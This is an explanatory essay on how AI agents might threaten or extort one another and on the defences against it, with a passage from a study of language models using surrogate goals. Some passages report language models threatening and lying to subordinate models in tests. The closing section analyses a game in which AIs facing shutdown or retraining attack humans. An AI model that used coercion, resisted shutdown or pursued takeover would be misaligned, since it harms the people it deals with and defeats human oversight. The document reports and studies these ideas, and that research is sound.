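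AI agents may be unusually good at committing to carry out a threat. A human plaintiff has to find a lawyer who can't quit, but an AI agent might show the target its code, or hand the dispute to a second agent built to go to trial after every refusal. The target would still have to check that the code it has seen is the code that will run.

Targets can also commit themselves in advance, and it is unclear who gains. *Factors of extortion scenarios* imagines two agents that can read each other's code perfectly. The target might commit to refusing, which would leave the threatener no reason to make the threat, but the threatener might just as plausibly commit to carrying it out, and then the target would pay. If both commit before seeing what the other has done, the target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict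 between AI systems, gives the example of two agents that each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of the same resource.

DiGiovanni describes one defence, in which an agent closes the channels through which it would learn of a threatener's commitments. A threatener gains nothing by committing early if the target can't find out. This is risky because the threatener can do the same.

Some language models already threaten each other in tests. Compassion in Machine Learning's *Coercion and deception in AI-to-AI management* (2026) examined what a manager model does when a subordinate model refuses a task. The results differed clearly by developer, and Anthropic's models neither threatened the subordinate nor lied about the outcome.

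### Giving in just rarely enough

An agent that always refuses suffers the full harm whenever a threat is real. One alternative is to give in at random, just rarely enough that making the threat isn't worthwhile.

The idea is easiest to see in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split $10 and both get nothing if the other refuses. Suppose the second player considers an even split fair but is offered only $3. If they accept with a probability slightly below 5/7, the first player, who gets $7 when the offer is accepted, averages slightly less than the $5 they would have gotten from an even split. The second player still gets $3 most of the time.

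The same reasoning gives a rule for threats. Let *q* be the chance that the target pays, *m* the cost of making the threat and *e* the cost of carrying it out. The threatener receives *s* if the target pays and loses *e* if it refuses, so on average the threat earns

*qs* − (1 − *q*)*e* − *m*.

This is no more than zero when

*q* ≤ (*m* + *e*)/(*s* + *e*).

In the running example, *m* is the $25 filing cost, *s* is the $180 demand and *e* is the $90 the plaintiff would lose at trial. If the plaintiff can drop the case after a refusal, *e* is zero.

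| The threatener | *m* | *e* | Most often the target can pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must file, and is bound to go to trial | $25 | $90 | 43% |
| Makes the demand for free, and is bound to go to trial | $0 | $90 | 33% |
| Must file, but can drop the case | $25 | $0 | 14% |
| Makes the demand for free, and can drop the case | $0 | $0 | 0% |

At exactly these rates the threatener breaks even, so the target should stay a little below them.

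A binding commitment makes a threat more frightening, but it also makes failure more expensive for the threatener. The target can therefore give in about three times as often to a plaintiff who is bound to go to trial as to one who isn't, without making the threat profitable. If the threatener can back down freely, the limit on how often the target can give in is *m*/*s*, so the target's average payment per demand must not exceed what the demand cost to make. A message that costs one cent to send and demands $180 should succeed at most once in 18,000 attempts, and one that costs nothing should never succeed.

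The rule requires the target to know the threatener's costs, and threateners have an incentive to exaggerate them. A plaintiff who pretends to be bound to go to trial but can drop the case would make a profit of about $52 per claim against a target that paid 43 per cent of the time. Unless it can verify the commitment, an agent should assume the threatener can back down.

The limit on how often the target pays also applies to the dispute as a whole, because a plaintiff who has filed can repeat the demand at no cost. A target that paid 14 per cent of the time on each of two demands would end up paying in about 26 per cent of disputes. An AI threatener might come back under a new name, so the target would need a way to recognise the same claim.

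### What refusing costs the target

When paying would save the target little, always refusing costs only slightly more than sometimes giving in. In the running example, refusing costs the target $200 if the plaintiff then drops the case, or an average of $210 if the plaintiff goes to trial. Giving in as often as the rule allows lowers the target's average cost to about $197 either way.

The difference is much larger when the threatened harm far exceeds the demand. Suppose Alice demands $1,000 from Bob and threatens to press a button that would destroy $10,000 of his money and cost her $500. If she is bound to carry out the threat when he refuses, Bob can pay one time in three without making the threat profitable for her. If she threatens him anyway, he loses $7,000 on average instead of the $10,000 he would lose by always refusing.

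Bob can give in more often if he retaliates. If he is certain to answer with a counterthreat that costs Alice another $2,000 and himself another $1,000, he can pay 71 per cent of the time, and his average loss falls to about $3,900.

The worst case for the target is a threat that is free both to make and to carry out. The rule then allows no payment, however great the harm. The threatener loses nothing by going ahead after a refusal, so a slight grudge or a slight hope of impressing the next target could be enough to make it do so. Unless the target can make the threat expensive, for example through a deposit or liability for the harm, it can only hope that the threatener has no such reason.

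### When refusal fails to deter

An AI agent's refusals, like a company's, deter only threateners who know about them beforehand. Suppose 30 per cent of AI agents pay the $180 and the rest refuse, and a plaintiff can't tell them apart. A claim brings in $54 on average and costs $25 to file, so the plaintiff sues them all, and every agent that refuses still pays $200 for a defence. The suits stop only when fewer than 14 per cent of agents pay the $180.

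Each refusal therefore helps other targets as well as the one that refuses. *Factors of extortion scenarios* compares measures against extortion to a public good, which benefits everyone but which each person would rather let others provide. AI could make this problem easier to solve, because a developer could set and publish one policy for thousands of copies of an agent, whereas a human defendant has to earn a reputation alone.

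Refusal also fails against threateners who enjoy the harm, like Guha's malicious plaintiffs, because *e* can then be negative. In the running example, *m* + *e* falls below zero for a plaintiff who values each dollar the target loses at more than about 55 cents, so this plaintiff gains even if the target never pays.

An agent that refuses all threats may also refuse people who are in the right. *Factors of extortion scenarios* distinguishes extortion from trade by what the threatener would do by default, perhaps meaning what they would do if they cared only about their own interests. By this test, the person with a 70 per cent chance of winning $1,000 is giving an honest warning, because a trial is worth $450 to them and they would sue anyway. An agent that mistook the warning for a bluff would pay $900 on average instead of settling for about $675.

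The test gives the wrong answer for the person with a 70 per cent chance of winning $300. This claimant would lose $40 by going to trial, so the threat to sue looks like extortion, even though the claim is probably sound. An agent that refuses everyone who wouldn't sue would let its owner cause small harms without paying for them. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests asking instead whether the average person is better off because such threats exist. Victims' threats to sue over small injuries could pass this second test, but an agent would have to look at the merits of each claim to apply it.

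Checking a claim may also be a better defence than refusing outright. In each game of *AREG* (Sakhawat, Anonta and Fahim, 2026), one language model has $100 and another tries to talk it out of as much of the money as possible. Models that asked for verification defended their money better than models that refused outright. The games tested persuasion rather than threats, but a demand letter usually contains both.

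### Aiming the threat at something harmless

Sometimes both sides miscalculate, and the threatener carries out the threat even though the target has refused to give in. A surrogate goal is meant to make this harmless. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* proposed giving an agent an extra, "meaningless" goal to attract threats, like a honeypot. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld had the idea in 2016, and Baumann's 2017 post named it.

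In an example from *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026), Alice tells Bob's AI agent that she will spend $100 on adverts attacking his business unless he leaves the local market. Bob has told his agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as about the adverts. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success. If the agent refuses and she burns it, Bob loses nothing.

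Suppose the adverts would cost Bob $5,000, Alice demands $1,000 in cash and the agent gives in 60 per cent of the time. Bob loses $2,600 on average when she threatens the adverts, but only $600 when she threatens to burn money. Alice makes $560 on average either way, so the surrogate goal doesn't discourage her from making threats.

Bob can discourage Alice more cheaply when she threatens to burn money than when she threatens the adverts. Under the rule for giving in, his agent can pay at most 9 per cent of the time to make her threat unprofitable. If she makes the threat anyway, that policy costs Bob about $4,600 on average when she threatens the adverts and about $90 when she threatens to burn money.

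Alice must have a reason to choose the harmless threat. Clifton suggests making the surrogate goal slightly cheaper to threaten. Oesterheld and colleagues mention making the agent slightly less likely to give in to the original threat, though this could hurt Bob if Alice ignores the surrogate goal. Alice must also believe the agent really cares about burned money. If she suspects it will refuse to give in because the threat is harmless, she will go back to the adverts.

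The threatener's costs may also be private. Baumann named private information as an obstacle in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* and modelled it in *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019), where only the threatener knows what each threat would cost to carry out. In a lawsuit, for example, a target might treat a plaintiff burning $90 as seriously as a trial that would cost the plaintiff $90. But a company whose salaried lawyer has nothing else to do can go to trial for free, so it would rather threaten a trial than burn money. DiGiovanni leaves private information out of the model, expecting that it won't much change which remedies are most promising. That may be too optimistic for lawsuits, where private information is one of the main reasons defendants pay weak claims.

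Clifton also raises the problem that an agent might want a second surrogate goal to protect the first, then a third to protect the second. If each has to be a little more tempting to threaten than the last, the agent could end up giving away much more than it would have with only the first.

### Surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could treat a threat to burn money like an ordinary threat. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, then checked and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company called ScamCo tells a restaurant owner to buy an expensive listing in its directory. In the ordinary version, ScamCo threatens to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the amount the rumours would have cost it.

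The researchers compared four methods.

1. A simple prompt explained surrogate goals to the model and told it to adopt one.
2. Fine-tuning trained the model on examples in which it responded to both kinds of threat in the same way.
3. A three-step method asked the model whether the scenario contained a threat to burn money, had it rewrite any such threat as an ordinary one, and then asked for a response to the rewritten version.
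4. A variant of the three-step method used a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

The three-step method gives the model each task in a separate conversation. When the model decides whether to give in, it sees only the ordinary threat, so it can't refuse on the grounds that burning money is harmless.

The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The researchers generally sampled 20 responses per scenario and compared how often a model gave in to the surrogate threat with how often it had originally given in to the ordinary one. Fine-tuning matched these rates most closely, the three-step method was nearly as close, and the simple prompt did much worse. GPT-3.5 often refused to rewrite threats, so the three-step method gave usable results for it in only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

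A surrogate goal should not affect what the agent does when nobody is making a threat. An agent with the surrogate goal of preventing money from being burned might waste its owner's resources campaigning against an art installation that burns banknotes. To test for this, the researchers wrote another 1,216 scenarios in which the model could stop money from burning for reasons unconnected with threats.

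| Method | Approximate change in how often the model acted to stop money burning |
|---|---|
| Three steps | 1 to 5 percentage points |
| Simple prompt, model reasons before answering | Slightly over 5 points |
| Fine-tuning | 9 points |
| Simple prompt, model answers directly | Over 10 points |

Fine-tuning and the three-step method had little or no effect on scores in tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding. The simple prompt made Claude 3 Opus score much worse, apparently because the model refused to answer more often, but it did not hurt GPT-4's scores. Oesterheld and colleagues prefer the three-step method overall because it barely changes the model's ordinary behaviour.

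These results measure consistency and don't show that the models gave in at a sensible rate. In early trials, some models seemed inclined never to give in, while even strong ones often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The researchers therefore told the models to ignore ineffective threats and always give in to highly effective ones. That instruction made the experiment possible, but an agent that followed it in public would invite threats.

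The study also had no live threatener, so it can't show whether one would choose to burn money instead of spreading rumours. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest measuring how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat. The study tested models from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may well follow the simple prompt better.

### Making every outcome better

A surrogate goal is a kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change to how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off as they would have been without it, however they would have bargained. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, illustrate this with the game of Chicken, in which two players each choose to dare or swerve, and the worst outcome is that both dare. Tossing a coin to decide who swerves would avoid that outcome, but a player who expects the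 other to swerve anyway will not agree to the toss.

In this version of the game, the second player can also concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second nothing. Swerving is always better for the second player than conceding, so ordinarily neither player expects a concession. But the two can agree beforehand to treat "dare" and "swerve" as words written on paper, and to let those words determine what they actually do.

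| What the players write | Original payoffs (first player, second player) | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the first player writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", the second concedes and the first hands over 3 of the 8. If both write "dare", they draw lots, with a 5/12 chance of the original disaster and a 7/12 chance of the outcome where both swerve. Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the players have the same reasons to dare or swerve as before. Both can accept the agreement even if they disagree completely about who would have backed down.

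Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that letting players pay each other made such agreements possible in many more randomly generated games. If the players can also sell an outsider a contract whose payout depends on the result, an improvement exists in almost any game where one side's gain isn't always the other's loss.

The Center on Long-Term Risk describes another version, in which two parties who fail to agree accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. In the running example, the equivalent would be a lottery that gives the plaintiff a 1 per cent chance of winning $1,000 from the target. If the target refused the demand, the plaintiff would on average gain $10 instead of losing $90, and the target would lose $10 instead of $210.

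This would attract more nuisance suits if plaintiffs knew about it before filing. A plaintiff who is bound to go to trial needs at least 43 per cent of targets to pay, but one who could rely on the lottery would need only 9 per cent. The Center on Long-Term Risk recognises the general problem and compares it to moral hazard. One condition it considers is that an agent must make the same demands it would have made if the other side had not joined the agreement. Two AI agents that can inspect each other's code might be able to verify this, but a company can't verify it for everyone who might sue.

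The parties might also have a new dispute over which improvement to adopt. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) addresses this with programs that renegotiate a bad outcome. Each program lists the alternatives it would accept, and the two move to one that is on both lists. A summary, *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, gives the example of two countries that dispute a territory worth 100, where a war would do 50 in damage to each. Renegotiation can guarantee that neither country ends up worse off than if it had let the other have the whole territory. The proof assumes that the agents commit independently, that each can verify the other's commitment, and that neither expects the other to punish it for offering to renegotiate.

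The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that surrogate goals may work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitment. A developer that forbids its AI from ever changing its goals, as a sensible precaution against misbehaviour, could accidentally rule out surrogate goals.

### Bargaining rules that give threats less weight

Two AI agents could also agree on a formula for dividing what they are bargaining over, but some formulas reward threats. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, a post by the pseudonymous Diffractor, examines one called the CoCo value. It splits the largest total the two sides could achieve together equally, then adjusts the shares by how much better one side would do than the other if each tried to come out as far ahead as possible. An agent that invents a way to do $1,000 of harm to the other at no cost to itself can therefore demand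 $500 not to use it, which gives both agents a reason to invent more harmful threats.

Diffractor's alternative starts from what would happen if talks failed and each side did what was best for itself, given what the other was doing. The two sides then split equally whatever they save by agreeing. The table applies both rules to lawsuits in which all costs are due at trial.

| Claim | Settlement under the CoCo value | Settlement under Diffractor's alternative |
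|---|---|---|
| Weak (1% chance of $1,000) | $60 | Nothing |
| Sound but small (70% chance of $300) | $185 | Nothing |
| Sound and large enough (70% chance of $1,000) | $675 | $675 |

The CoCo value gives the weak claim $60, the same as splitting the difference over the whole trial, an approach Rasmusen called a misconception. Diffractor's rule corrects this by ignoring threats that the plaintiff would not carry out. But the person with the small, sound claim then gets nothing, just as with flat refusal.

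The alternative rule offers less protection when the defendant has to spend first. In Rosenberg and Shavell's game, if talks fail after the plaintiff has filed, the defendant spends $200 on a defence and the plaintiff withdraws. Each side is acting in its own interest at that point, so the rule uses this outcome as the baseline. The two sides then split the $200 that settling saves, and the plaintiff gets $100.

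Diffractor presents the rule as an unfinished idea. Many games have several outcomes in which each side does its best given what the other does, and agents could argue about which to start from. The rule is also hard to extend to more than two parties. A commenter objected that an agent free to choose its policy in advance could choose to carry out its threats, in which case ignoring them would be a mistake. The commenter also noted that agents might change their own preferences before bargaining to get a better starting point. An AI agent that could make itself enjoy going to trial would turn an empty threat into one that counts under the rule.

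## Giving threateners something to lose

A target's own policy can do little about a threatener who loses nothing by making a threat or carrying it out. Courts, regulators and the platforms that deliver messages can do more by requiring a deposit, charging for each message, or holding someone with money liable for the harm.

### The judgment-proof problem

Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) analyses people who can cause more harm than they can pay for. Someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability the same as a $30,000 one, because $30,000 is all they have to lose.

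Let *g* be what someone gains from a risky act, *r* the chance that it does harm, *H* the size of the harm and *L* the most that anyone can collect. Leaving aside the cost of precautions, the act benefits society when

*g* > *rH*,

but it benefits the person when

*g* > *r* × min(*H*, *L*).

The person therefore has too little to fear whenever *H* is larger than *L*. Suppose an act earns $5,000 and has a 10 per cent chance of doing $100,000 of harm. The expected harm is $10,000, but someone who has only $30,000 to lose expects to pay just $3,000, so they go ahead.

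The problem is smaller when courts punish only carelessness. Suppose $2,000 of precautions would halve the risk. If this person must pay for any harm they cause, the precautions save them $1,500 on average and aren't worth buying. If they owe nothing when they are careful, the precautions save them $3,000 on average and are worth buying. A rule that penalises people for sending demands without checking them may therefore influence a sender with little money more than a rule that penalises every failed claim.

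*Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, by Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, separates people who can't pay a penalty from people whom nobody catches, which earlier writers had often treated as the same problem. The people nobody catches may include rich senders who stay anonymous. Verifying identity helps only with anonymity, since a sender with a verified name may still own nothing. A deposit helps with both problems, because whoever holds it can take the money without having to find the sender.

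| Remedy | Who holds the money | Who judges abuse | Effect on a poor but honest claimant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refundable deposit | A court, platform or other neutral party | The holder or an independent assessor | Has to find the money first, and may lose it by mistake |
| Charge for each message or claim | The recipient or platform, which keeps it | Nobody | Pays every time, even when in the right |
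| Compulsory insurance | An insurer | A court, though the insurer decides whom to cover | Pays a premium, or can't get cover |
| Liability of an owner or funder | The owner or funder, until a court orders payment | A court | Pays nothing directly, but may find no backer |
| Verified identity | Nobody | Whoever keeps the record of complaints | Pays little, but may lack the right documents |

### A deposit with an imperfect judge

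Suppose a platform delivers demands from AI agents. An agent can send the $180 demand at no cost and drop it after a refusal. One target in ten pays, and the other nine ask an assessor to review the demand. The assessor catches 80 per cent of empty demands but also condemns 5 per cent of sound ones.

An empty demand earns $18 on average. Its sender loses the deposit 72 per cent of the time (80 per cent of nine-tenths), so a $25 deposit removes the profit. A claimant with a sound case would lose $1.25 on average if every target refused the demand. A flat charge would need to be $18 to have the same effect, and honest claimants would pay it in full.

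In general, if *q* is the share of targets who pay, *s* the demand and *c* the share of empty demands that the assessor catches, the deposit has to be at least

*qs* / ((1 − *q*)*c*).

| Empty demands caught | Sound demands condemned | Deposit needed | Average loss to a sound claimant whom targets always refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | $25 | $1.25 |
| 80% | 20% | $25 | $5 |
| 40% | 5% | $50 | $2.50 |
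| 40% | 20% | $50 | $10 |
| 40% | 40% | $50 | $20 |

In the last row, the assessor can't tell the two kinds of claim apart, so the deposit is no better than a charge. Deposits also work badly when targets give in easily. If half the targets paid, the deposit would have to be $225, which is more than the demand.

The forfeited deposit should go to the target, like a court fine. But this would give the target a reason to accuse honest claimants. A $2 fee for disputing a demand, refunded to targets who win, would remove that incentive. A target would then lose 65 cents on average by accusing a sound claimant just to win the deposit, but would still gain about $20 by disputing an empty demand.

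A badly designed deposit can make an empty threat credible. Suppose the plaintiff in the running example must deposit $100, which is forfeited if the plaintiff withdraws and returned if the case goes to trial. Withdrawing now costs the plaintiff $100, while going to trial costs only $90, so the plaintiff would rather go to trial. To prevent this, the deposit must also be at risk at trial.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for limiting floods of AI-written submissions, rejects deposits because they discriminate against people with few resources. This objection is stronger for larger claims. With the more accurate assessor, a deposit of about $694 would be needed to stop empty demands for $5,000, and many people with sound claims couldn't raise that much. Waiving the deposit for people who can't afford it would let threateners with no money make empty demands again. A lawyer or funder could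 pay the deposit instead, if the claim was large enough to be worth checking.

*Flow-by-Flow* also objects to letting one deposit cover several submissions. An agent that sent 1,000 demands on a single $25 deposit would risk 2.5 cents on each.

### Charges and limits

A charge is simpler because nobody has to judge what counts as abuse. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 cases from 11 jurisdictions in which officials or other credible sources blamed AI for a surge in requests. Some German social courts, for example, largely attributed a 55 per cent rise in their caseload in 2025 to AI-written claims. The study can't show how much of any surge AI caused. In nearly all the cases, people used AI to write text that they then submitted themselves, so fully automated requests could increase the volume much further.

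In 14 of the cases, governments responded by making requests harder to submit. Australia, for instance, considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests. Schmitz and colleagues expect such measures to work and to be quick to introduce, but warn that the measures mostly deter people who are poor or less comfortable with technology. Many jurisdictions also forbid charging people to apply for welfare.

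People can adapt to a charge by packing more into each request. A patent application lists numbered "claims" that define what the inventor wants to protect. *Flow-by-Flow* reports that after the European Patent Office began charging for extra claims in 2008, applicants filed fewer but kept their protection just as broad. A fee per demand could likewise produce fewer but longer demands, each of which would cost more to answer.

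The Netherlands tried a narrower measure against a surge of objections to property valuations. It barred companies that file them for homeowners from collecting fees on certain types of request. This removes the companies' profit on those requests without charging homeowners who have a real complaint.

Limiting the number of requests costs an honest person no money. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), a study of freight markets that use AI models, cites a 2021 finding by Arnosti and colleagues that too many applications can make a matching platform much less useful, and that limiting them restores its value. Applicants send too many because each ignores the time that others spend reading them. But a limit of ten demands a month does little to restrain a sender who can pose as a hundred different people.

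### Insurance

Someone with $30,000 has little reason to insure voluntarily against $100,000 of harm because, as Shavell points out, seven-tenths of the premium would cover harm they couldn't have paid for anyway. Compulsory insurance makes them take account of all the harm. A fair premium for the act that earns $5,000 would be $10,000, so they would give up the act.

Requiring insurance is also less likely to exclude poor people than requiring a minimum level of wealth. In one of Shavell's examples, a chemical plant could cause several million dollars of harm but causes about $100,000 on average. Requiring the owner to have $2 million would exclude people who would gladly pay $100,000 to operate it. However, *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell 2005) finds that insurance requirements can also exclude people with few assets.

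An insured person has less reason to be careful, so the remedy fails if the insurer can't see how its customers behave. An insurer could easily count an AI agent's demands and the complaints about them, but it would find it harder to tell whether the agent had checked its claims. Courts may also refuse to enforce insurance for conduct that is against public policy, which probably includes deliberate extortion.

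### Owners who answer for their agents

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that an AI agent "can owe nothing", so the duty to pay has to fall on someone else. Shavell concluded that making another party liable reduces risk to the extent that this party has money at stake and can control whoever does the harm. A company that runs its own agent usually meets both conditions. A penniless owner has no money at stake, and the developer of a freely downloadable model may be unable to control the agents that run on it.

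*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) reports that under Singapore's January 2026 guidance, organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. The European Union's new product liability directive, which member states had to adopt into national law by December 2026, makes producers liable for defects in AI systems, including those that arise from learning after release. But an agent that sends empty threats because its owner told it to may not be defective. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

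Businesses are acting before the law settles. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that banks have begun to block outside AI agents from customers' accounts. This protects the banks, but it also shuts out customers whose agents have done nothing wrong.

*Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes making an agent's provider responsible for ignoring limits on how often the agent may contact a platform, and the platform responsible for arbitrarily excluding certified agents. Providers of high-risk agents might also have to buy insurance or post a bond. *The Agent Economy* (2026) would start with owner liability and move gradually towards insurance and deposits, because liable owners will keep their agents under tight control, though that control is an advantage for the targets of threats.

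Honest claimants lose out when backers turn them away. Suppose an AI company owed the target $200 whenever a claim drafted by its model failed in court. The person with a 70 per cent chance of winning $300 would cost the company $60 on average, the same as they would cost an insurer. A company that charged $20 a month would probably refuse to draft the claim.

### Agents that can be copied

An agent's reputation restrains it only if the reputation is expensive to replace. After a platform blocks an abusive agent, a copy of it may soon appear under another name. If registering a name costs $100 and the agent can send 1,000 demands before anyone blocks it, registration adds only 10 cents to the cost of each demand.

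In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) distinguish two ways to identify an AI agent. "Thin" identity connects each action to a responsible human, while "thick" identity picks out the AI agent itself, as a unit with stable goals that penalties can influence. They compare AI copies to twins, Anna and Betty. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If the twins are happy as long as either succeeds, Anna will gladly take the blame for Betty.

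The proposed solution is the "A-corp", a company that AIs run and identifiable humans own. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Every official act would need a digital certificate, so a victim could trace the act to the company and its owners. An AI in charge of the company's money would have good reason to give control only to other AIs that shared its goals. Over time, this should make each company behave like a single agent, without anyone having to settle the philosophical question of how many AIs it contains.

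The A-corp could still be judgment-proof. Its owners would normally risk only what they had invested, so a company with $25 in the bank could threaten as freely as a patent firm's shell company. Arbel and colleagues want courts to make owners pay personally when an A-corp has too little money for what it does, and they expect registration and funding requirements to discourage people from creating thousands of A-corps. Much of the deterrence would have to come from those requirements, because suing an owner costs the target money too. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki would ban companies run by algorithms, arguing that they would mostly be useful for crime.

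Identity checks can also exclude honest people. More than 100 jurisdictions have some form of digital identity, according to Schmitz and colleagues, but the quality varies greatly. *Flow-by-Flow* points out that a sender penalised by one institution can move to another unless institutions share their records. It rejects such sharing as a form of surveillance.

### Would owning property make AIs safer?

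In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) consider future AIs that are roughly as capable as humans and have goals that people don't share. Such an AI would be its developer's property, and the developer would want to shut it down or retrain it. They model the conflict as a game in which each side can either ignore the other or attack, where attacking means trying to permanently stop the other from pursuing its goals.

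| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AIs |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs ignore the humans | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. It gets 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side stays peaceful, and 1,000 instead of nothing if the other side attacks. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although both would prefer peace. Threatening the AIs with punishment doesn't help, because they already expect to lose everything, which makes them what Shavell calls "judgment-proof."

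Promising not to delete the AIs might help, but only if the payoffs are right. If the promise means that AIs who submit to human control get 1,500 and humans get 3,500, neither side gains by changing course. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such division would work. The AIs would need more than 1,000 to submit, and humans would need more than 3,000 to prefer control to leaving the AIs alone, for a total of more than 4,000.

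Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. An AI might, for example, design a vaccine in return for computing power. In their model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, and the two can keep trading as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained more than the 5,000 that a successful attack would bring. Courts could also fine an AI that owned property, in proportion to the offence.

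The result depends heavily on patience. Salib and Goldstein assume that the two sides value later trades as much as earlier ones, and say that dropping this assumption would generally just mean more trades were needed. But in their model, trading beats attacking only if the value of each trade falls by less than 0.06 per cent from one to the next. If it falls by 0.1 per cent, even an endless series of trades is worth only 3,000, which is less than the gain from attacking. Larger gains from each trade would raise this limit.

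They acknowledge that the two sides must not know which trade will be the last, because neither would have a reason to hold back after it. Trade makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it, because even with contracts, a side that expects an attack should still attack first.

Another objection is that property would help AIs grow strong enough to win a war. Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs the right to copy or improve themselves or to keep their affairs fully private, and would penalise attempts to gain dangerous power. They accept that these limits would not restrain an AI with little to fear from war and nothing to gain from trade. But they argue that moderately powerful AIs without rights would almost certainly attack anyway, so granting rights would at worst delay a war. If that assumption is too pessimistic, rights could give AIs the means to start a war that would not otherwise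 have happened.

The model also leaves out threats, since each side can only attack or ignore the other. Property would make some threats less attractive. An AI that expected to earn $3 from each future trade would give up a $180 demand if making the demand was certain to lose it more than 60 trades. But property could also make an empty threat credible, because an AI with $100 of its own could pay in advance for the trial in the running example.
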